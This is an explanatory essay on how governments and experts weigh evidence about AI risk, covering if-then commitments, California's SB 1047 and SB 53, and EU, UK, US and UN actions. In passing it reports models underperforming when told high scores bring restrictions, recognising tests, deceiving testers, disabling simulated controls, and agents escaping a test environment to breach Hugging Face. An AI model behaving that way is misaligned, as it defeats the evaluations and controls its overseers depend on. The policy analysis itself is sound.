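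Some of the disagreement is about values. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of European policy experts, 36% expected AI to have transformative impacts within two decades and 18% expected extreme risks, but several respondents worried more about nearer, less extreme harms. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to spend money preventing fraud today or preventing a catastrophe that will probably never happen. The answer also depends on which experts are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists, and of those whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe and 1% in Africa.

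People who disagree about the odds can still agree on some policies. By the rule in the earlier worked example, a measure is worthwhile if the probability of danger is higher than the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a measure costs 1% as much as the catastrophe it would prevent. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should support it, and someone who puts it at 0.12% should oppose it. If the measure costs 0.1% as much as the catastrophe, both should support it.

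### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an *evidence dilemma*: AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 warns more starkly that the evidence may become clear only when "it may be too late to act on it".

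One cause of the delay is that tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests.

Developers also know things outsiders don't, including what data they used and what went wrong in their tests. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell.

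Deciding how much evidence to wait for is most difficult when a rule would be expensive and hard to reverse. A limited rule that officials can lift within weeks is less likely to entrench a mistake, and it may produce some of the missing evidence.

### The case for a high bar

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers published the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which criticises the statement, quotes its main condition that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The condition applies to policies that are hard to undo, so it allows more modest early action.

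Bommasani's group wanted governments to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Suppose 5 in 100 untrained people could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 6 in 100 could do it with a chatbot. A perfect rule for chatbots would stop one of the six, while checks by the companies that sell the biological materials might stop all six.

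This discipline is useful, but the answer depends on what a new model is compared with. If each model makes success 10% more likely than the one before it, every release looks acceptable next to the last, but after ten releases success is 2.6 times as likely as at the start. A regulator therefore needs to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with models already on sale.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen signatories, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor object to using probabilities of catastrophe at all. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they argue that such estimates are meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Nobody can check a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation the way an insurer can check its forecasts of house fires against millions of houses. A law that depends on the figure therefore looks more scientific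 than it is.

The objection is a strong reason to doubt any particular number but a weaker reason to do nothing, because a government that allows a technology is also judging, without saying so, that the danger is small enough. The gap between 0.12% and 20% supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of the figures, but it doesn't show that the lower figure is safer to use.

Their more recent writing puts less weight on what cannot be known. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into institutions exactly as they are. They warn that the second group can block real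 improvements, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, to become central to managing the risks.

If they are right about the pace, governments have more time to learn and the case for waiting is stronger. The main threat to that view is AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test for this regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

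### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that existing evidence is biased in ways that hide some risks. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publicly explaining the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler biases remain after developers train those statements away. An unprecedented disaster also leaves no evidence until it happens.

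The interests of the AI research community may add to the bias. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers that found values such as performance far more prominent than users' rights or ethical principles. They also cite a finding that most computer science faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. These are good reasons to expect gaps in the evidence, but they do not show how large the missing risks are. A biased literature could also exaggerate some dangers, because alarming results also attract attention.

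Casper and colleagues' sharpest criticism is that the 2024 statement did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving personal views, but it did not name the companies. In July 2025, the same seventeen people and three others published a follow-up article that listed many outside roles, including some that Casper and colleagues had complained about.

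A policymaker should have known about these ties, but they do not refute the argument, and Casper's list shows no such connection for several of the seventeen. People on the other side face similar charges. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

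The most useful part of the critique is its distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits which systems developers may build or sell and what they may do with them. *Process regulation* governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to test, document and report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, because nobody can tell whether it would do more good than harm. But the same ignorance makes process regulation more valuable, because it is meant to produce the missing evidence.

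Without such rules, companies have a reason not to look for risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help an opponent in court. If the law requires every large developer to record risks, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping no records, and a court can compare its records with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for such regulation, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

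### What process rules cost

Casper and colleagues say that process rules impose much lighter burdens than substantive ones, but they give no figures. The burden is proportionally larger for developers who spend less. Suppose a full set of risk reports costs $2 million. That adds 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million model, but 20% to the cost of a $10 million model. Many proposals therefore apply only above a certain level of spending or computing power. Casper and colleagues admit these are poor measures of danger, but argue that a mistake usually means only some unnecessary paperwork.

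They also point out that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That suggests a law would add little cost, but it also means that some of the information would exist without one. A law would help mainly by covering companies that have made no promises, setting common standards that let outsiders compare results, and penalizing companies that leave things out.

Process rules can restrict a product as severely as a ban. Europe's approval procedure for genetically modified crops kept them out of the fields while governments left the applications undecided. An AI company that must file a report when it releases a model can still sell the model. If an official must approve the report first, the company can't sell the model until then, and the rule needs the same justification as a temporary ban. The claim that process rules impose a light burden applies best to those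 that only require a company to file a report.

The opposite danger is that reporting replaces action. The American acid rain programme had to report to Congress every January, and for years its reports contained no recommendations. An AI agency could likewise collect thousands of documents that nobody reads. Others worry that reporting will lead to stricter rules, and Casper and colleagues reply that people would still have to find the information persuasive. For the same reason, there is no guarantee that anyone will act on it.

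The claim that ignorance favours process regulation is therefore convincing for reporting duties that apply only to the largest developers and let them keep selling their products. Even these duties are worth their cost only if some plausible finding would change a decision.

### Common ground

The July 2025 article by Bommasani's group overlaps with much of the list of fifteen goals. The group wants governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also acknowledges that tobacco and oil companies used uncertainty to hold back policy. Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

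Some differences remain. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on thresholds for computing power or spending to decide who must comply, while Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds until governments can assess risks themselves. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise defences outside the AI companies more. But people on both sides would support a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and test results.

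They agree mostly about collecting evidence, but they have not agreed what finding would justify stopping a model's release. Until they do, better evidence could lead to the same argument again.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment settles in advance how much evidence is enough to act, as the American task force on chlorofluorocarbons did in 1975. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises to strengthen security, limit use and monitor its model live if the model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of them built around promises like this.

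An invented example about cyberattacks shows how the parts fit together:

1. The developer names the danger, which is that its model could break into a well-defended company network without expert help.
2. It sets a threshold. The model crosses it by completing, at least half the time, hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.
3. It states the response. Before the model reaches the threshold, the company will restrict access to vetted customers and protect the model against theft.
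4. It works out how much time it needs. The safeguards take six months to build, and the company tests its models every three months, so a warning may come three months late. It needs nine months' notice.
5. It sets an alert level below the threshold to provide that notice.

The right alert level depends on how fast AI improves. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that speed, an alert at 3.3 hours gives nine months' notice. The UN panel put the doubling time for the complexity of AI tasks at four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If hacking ability doubles every four months, the company has to set the alert at 1.7 hours to give the same notice. A model that manages two-hour tasks today would trigger the 1.7-hour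 alert but not the 3.3-hour one.

People who disagree about the danger can accept this arrangement. Someone who thinks the model will never reach the threshold expects to pay for little more than the tests, while someone who expects it to do so next year gets a promise of safeguards before the harm occurs.

However, the measurements may be disputed. A test shows what a model did on one occasion, and its real ability may be greater. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. The developer usually runs the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and loses money if the model crosses the threshold.

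One remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that an inconclusive test counts as a warning. Several companies did something like this in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This approach makes missing a hazard less likely but causes more false alarms.

A company can also change its thresholds as it approaches them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The highest safety levels in Anthropic's policy were still undefined when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it. Revision can be legitimate, since the first thresholds were guesses and governments greatly improved the Montreal Protocol by revising it. Loosening a limit after seeing a test result is more suspicious, and requiring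 outside approval would make it harder to do. In 2025 few outsiders were checking whether companies kept these promises, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

Some harms give no usable warning. Fake intimate images spread through many small acts, and a gradual loss of people's ability to think for themselves has no obvious threshold. A new ability may also appear between tests. Once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the model, so for such models every condition has to apply before release. If-then commitments work best for dangers that grow measurably and that the promised response could still prevent.

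### How far the histories carry over

The six histories are more useful for deciding how to organise research on AI than for judging whether AI is dangerous. People remember most of them because the hazard turned out to be real, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a new technology is to be harmful. They show how a company's control of the data, or the lack of any trigger for action, can keep a question open for decades. Both problems can arise with AI, although it differs from the earlier cases in several ways that affect how the lessons apply.

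AI changes while people study it, whereas a chlorofluorocarbon molecule behaved in 1990 exactly as it had in 1974, so old measurements stayed valid. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold during a two-year study. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. A single large study like the acid rain programme would be out of date before it was finished, and even the Montreal Protocol's four-year reviews would be too slow. Continuous monitoring with frequent decision dates suits AI better.

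Like the lead industry, AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own products. But Robert Kehoe had almost no competitors, whereas thousands of outside researchers can test AI models that companies sell or publish. These researchers can learn a good deal about how a model behaves, but much less about how its developer trained it or what its unreleased successor can do. Disclosure rules would therefore be more useful for AI than they would have been for acid rain, where public agencies already had most of the data.

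The benefits of AI are also much larger than those of a spray can propellant. A broad restriction on AI might delay medical research or useful tools for hundreds of millions of people, so the delays to modified crops are a closer comparison. This raises the amount of evidence needed for a broad ban but barely affects the amount needed for a reporting rule, which leaves the benefits in place.

Some AI failures appear only when large numbers of people use a system, so learning about AI depends partly on using it, as was true of the Bangladeshi aubergine. That favours releasing a system in stages, starting with a limited group, over banning it completely or publishing its weights immediately.

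Rivalry between states makes restraint harder than it was for any of the earlier technologies. Free-riding slowed climate policy, and a country that slows its AI companies alone may also fear that a rival will gain a military or economic lead. For some risks, though, the comparison with climate change is too pessimistic. If an unsafe system is most likely to harm people where it is built or used, the government there gains from safety rules even if no one else adopts them, much as the United States stood to gain from controlling chlorofluorocarbons alone.

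Finally, some of the harms feared from AI are forecasts, as ozone loss was when American agencies banned most chlorofluorocarbon sprays. But Molina and Rowland's ozone forecast rested on chemical reactions that laboratories could measure one at a time, and the National Academy could calculate an expected loss and a range around it. Experiments have shown AI systems deceiving their testers and disabling simulated controls, but researchers have no agreed way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from those results.

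## What governments have done while AI experts disagree

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and announced that he would get advice from leading researchers. Exactly one year later, he signed a narrower law that drew on their report. Few cases allow such a close comparison of decisions before and after a study, because the same official made both decisions about largely the same companies.

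### The veto of SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered *frontier models*, the largest and most capable AI systems, if training them took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, adopt safeguards, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill.

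In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he would not accept a bill "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI's abilities and risks were developing. He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

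A study could supply the analysis Newsom wanted, but legislators could have changed the bill's coverage without one. In his veto message, Newsom set no deadline and named no finding that would persuade him to sign. He promised to keep working with the legislature in its next session, though, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener denied that the bill lacked empirical support, and pointed out that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

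The appeal to evidence was probably not the only reason for the veto. Large technology companies opposed the bill. Eight of the state's representatives in Washington also took the unusual step of intervening against it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Nine months of study

Newsom gave the task to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Li and one of the report's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had signed the 2024 statement that asked for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to undo.

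The group took its account of the science largely from the first International AI Safety Report, then added results from tests and simulations, historical comparisons, and comments from outside experts. It ran no experiments itself. Its members rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. This broader definition of evidence made Newsom's demand for evidence easier to meet.

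They drew most of their lessons from three histories:

- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program that copied itself from machine to machine infected 5–10% of connected computers within a day, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network grew. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should deal with safety while a technology's design can still change.
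- **Tobacco.** Companies knew more about the dangers than they told the public, so governments should require disclosure.
- **Oil.** Companies contradicted their own scientists, so outsiders should check what companies say about risk.

All three are histories of real dangers. The group also briefly described pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked, but it included no false alarms and no useful products that regulators had kept off the market. Bommasani and colleagues did warn that AI companies may not have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

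Governments had more direct evidence that information was missing. A 2024 index scored 14 leading developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

The evidence of danger also grew during the study. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards as a precaution, and Google reported that a model had reached its early-warning level for cyberattacks. Most of this evidence came from the developers and would have appeared without the study, but it made a second veto for lack of evidence harder to defend.

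The group did not endorse any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about safety, security and testing, and that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents. The system would start with a narrow list of incidents, because too many reports can hide the important ones, and officials would review the list often.

### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

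Wiener had introduced a more modest bill, SB 53, in January 2025. On 9 July, 22 days after the group published its report, he expanded the bill into a disclosure measure based on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
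|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Models that took over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with testing and reasonable safeguards | Developer must publish a plan and follow it, but chooses its content |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn the model off | No requirement |
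| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Models used inside the company | Safety duties before use | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

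The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the group's report and repeats several of its principles, including those on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The report therefore changed what the law contained, but it does not explain everything the law left out.

Many of the cuts came in the last weeks before the vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, although Bommasani and colleagues had called outside assessment of risk essential. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.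 They also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), criticises how few people the law protects.

One reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only models above a certain size. SB 53 also has a size threshold, and its main duties fall only on rich companies. Either he had changed his mind about such thresholds in the year between the bills, or they had mattered less to him than the burden on developers.

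The year of study probably caused little delay. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a replacement was unlikely to become law before the end of the 2025 session, and the group finished early enough for one to pass by then. The veto did delay the two bills' shared duties by about a year, and compulsory audits by much longer, since California still has none.

It is harder to say whether the study made the law possible. The legislature had already passed a stronger bill, so only the governor's consent was missing. The study, which he had commissioned, gave him a respectable reason to sign SB 53, which Anthropic supported. But he might have signed a bill with such light requirements without the study.

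### The breach that SB 53 did not cover

The law's supporters hoped it would produce evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to the law that Ziosi (2026) wrote with Scott Singer and others who had worked on the 2025 report, presents this as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies describe their risks and precautions, and public bodies check what they say. Some of the people involved have since moved between policy work and industry, including Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic.

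In the first major incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The state said the breach did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. In September 2025, legislators had also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Developers might have had to report the breach under SB 1047, which would have covered cases in which a model acted on its own and demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

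The public learned of this breach anyway, but a less visible one might have stayed secret. A narrow list was consistent with the group's advice, as long as officials widened it when experience showed gaps. Officials soon began to widen it. On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that defeated security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch".

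The order again sought expert advice, this time on specific questions. Newsom named four advisers, including the AI policy scholars Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). State agencies had to recommend whether to require shutdown controls, wider incident reporting and independent inspectors inside AI companies. Their recommendations were due on 16 November, 59 days after the order, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). New duties for companies would generally still need a new law.

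Newsom had also signed two laws on auditing that month. One lets the state certify independent auditors, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. As Moses points out, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

### Europe waits for technical standards

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and its rules take effect on different dates. Bans on a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, began in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

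The EU postponed a different part of the Act. AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place count as *high-risk*. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked to delay them.

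The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets general goals, and European standards bodies turn them into detailed instructions. A company that follows the instructions can presume that it complies with the Act. The standards bodies missed the Commission's target date of April 2025.

Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI but kept its duties for the most powerful models, where experts disagree much more about the danger. Bias in decisions about jobs and loans is one of the main reasons for the high-risk rules. Bommasani and colleagues list bias among the AI risks with clear, established evidence, so missing evidence of harm does not explain the delay.

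Concern about competitiveness probably contributed to the postponement. It was part of a wider package to simplify digital rules, which came after the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology firms. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The package also reduced some burdens that had nothing to do with late standards. But the standards were late, and a company that built a compliance system without them might have had to rebuild it.

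The Commission first proposed that the duties begin a fixed time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by a final date in any case. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, and nobody can extend the delay by finishing the standards late. But the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

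### Britain tests without a law

Britain has put more effort into testing AI than into regulating it. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's staff examine leading models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards, often before the models are released. In a December 2025 review, the institute reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

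In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government said that AI would need legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured". This put research first, but ministers did not say how anyone would recognise a mature understanding. The Labour Party won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The new government then postponed the bill several times, and Britain still has no such law.

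The institute's results do not seem to have caused the delay. Press reports in 2025 gave other reasons, including a wish to stay close to the Trump administration and a plan to combine AI safety with a disputed copyright law. Developers can use the institute's findings to repair their models, so the research is useful even without a law. But the institute depends on their cooperation for early access to models, and it cannot stop a release.

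### Washington against the states

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation removed a federal source of evidence about risk, though it was not a call for more research. In June 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

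Republicans in Congress then tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the plan. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of these efforts argued mainly that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies in their competition with China. According to Moses, the task force's targets include California's laws.

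New York and Illinois have joined California in requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government has no comparable law.

### The evidence that reaches American regulators

Federal agencies often ask the public for comments before they write rules or guidance. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence people supply in comments on AI. They found 40 requests, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and led to some official response. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers had 2,664 left after removing comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files.

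The study used language models to extract the citations and checked the results against 107 hand-labelled comments. It then sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to a business |
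|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, which is some evidence that companies don't overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least in public comments. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more legal and government sources, so an industry's evidence may come through its trade association instead. About 42% of citations to research articles were to *preprints*, papers that no journal or conference had yet reviewed.

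More than half of the 779 commenters counted in this part of the study cited work from their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. The 38 included companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups.

Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, since companies bring so little evidence themselves. But the researchers did not check which companies had made such calls, or whether any comment delayed a rule, so the suggestion is untested. Citation counts do not measure quality, and a company's comment about its own product may be informative without citing anything. The many citations from civil society groups also do not prove that those groups are "honest brokers", the study's term for people who widen the choices available to a regulator, because an advocate can cite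 fifty sources that all support one side.

### A panel with no decision attached

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on civilian AI and publish a yearly summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

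The UN panel prepared its first report, a preliminary one, in July 2026 for a meeting in Geneva where governments discuss AI. No treaty or national law obliges anyone to act on it. The Montreal Protocol's scientific assessments have more influence because they inform compulsory reviews of the treaty's controls. The UN panel is closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in its early years, but may still help countries that cannot afford their own institutes.

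### The five questions applied to AI

The table applies the questions drawn from the earlier histories to these decisions.

| Decision | What is allowed meanwhile? | Which decision would the answer change? | Who controls the data? | When does it end? | What follows from each result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2024 veto and study | Models stay on sale | Which bill the governor would sign | Mostly developers; academics wrote the report | No formal deadline; finished June 2025 | Nothing fixed in advance |
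| SB 53 | Models stay on sale if developers disclose | Whom the law covers; effect on later laws unclear | Developers, with some reports to the state | Yearly reviews from January 2027 | Officials advise; legislators need not act |
| EU postponement | High-risk systems stay on sale without the new duties | None about danger; companies await standards | Standards bodies, with industry taking part | December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties start automatically |
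| British testing | Models stay on sale | Developers' repairs; effect on a future law unclear | Developers grant early access; the institute runs its own tests | No date | Unclear |
| US federal testing | Models stay on sale, subject to state laws | Unclear | Developers and the federal centre | No date | Unclear |
| UN panel | Whatever each country allows | None specified | Mostly published research | Yearly reports | Governments discuss them |

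Only the European postponement has an automatic consequence, which takes effect on a set date. None of these governments has said what finding about a model's abilities would oblige it to restrict that model. If-then commitments of that kind are still found mostly in AI companies' own safety plans.

### Was the waiting worthwhile?

The best argument for Newsom's veto is that AI changed soon afterwards. SB 1047 identified dangerous models partly by the cost of training them. Within months, developers were improving models by having them use more computing power when answering questions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that models could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before. SB 1047 might therefore have missed some of the models it was meant to cover.

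SB 53 has the same weakness, because it still relies on the computing power used in training. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general change who counts as a large developer, so every update now needs a new law.

Defenders of delay can also point out that SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, while California's criteria for certifying auditors are not due until May 2027. Companies might have paid for audits before anyone had agreed how to carry them out. In Europe, makers of high-risk AI systems had a similar complaint about the missing standards.

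These arguments are much weaker against requiring disclosure. Developers did not need a technical standard to publish a safety plan or tell the state about a serious incident, and California could have required both a year earlier. The leading companies published a good deal voluntarily in 2025, so the delay may have kept little information from the public in their case, but nobody knows what the less open companies would have had to report.

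Even for audits, waiting until the profession is ready may keep it from developing. Chemical companies had little reason to finish their substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons until governments threatened controls, and few people will train to audit frontier models if no developer has to hire them. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, giving auditors more than four years to prepare, but legislators removed the requirement.
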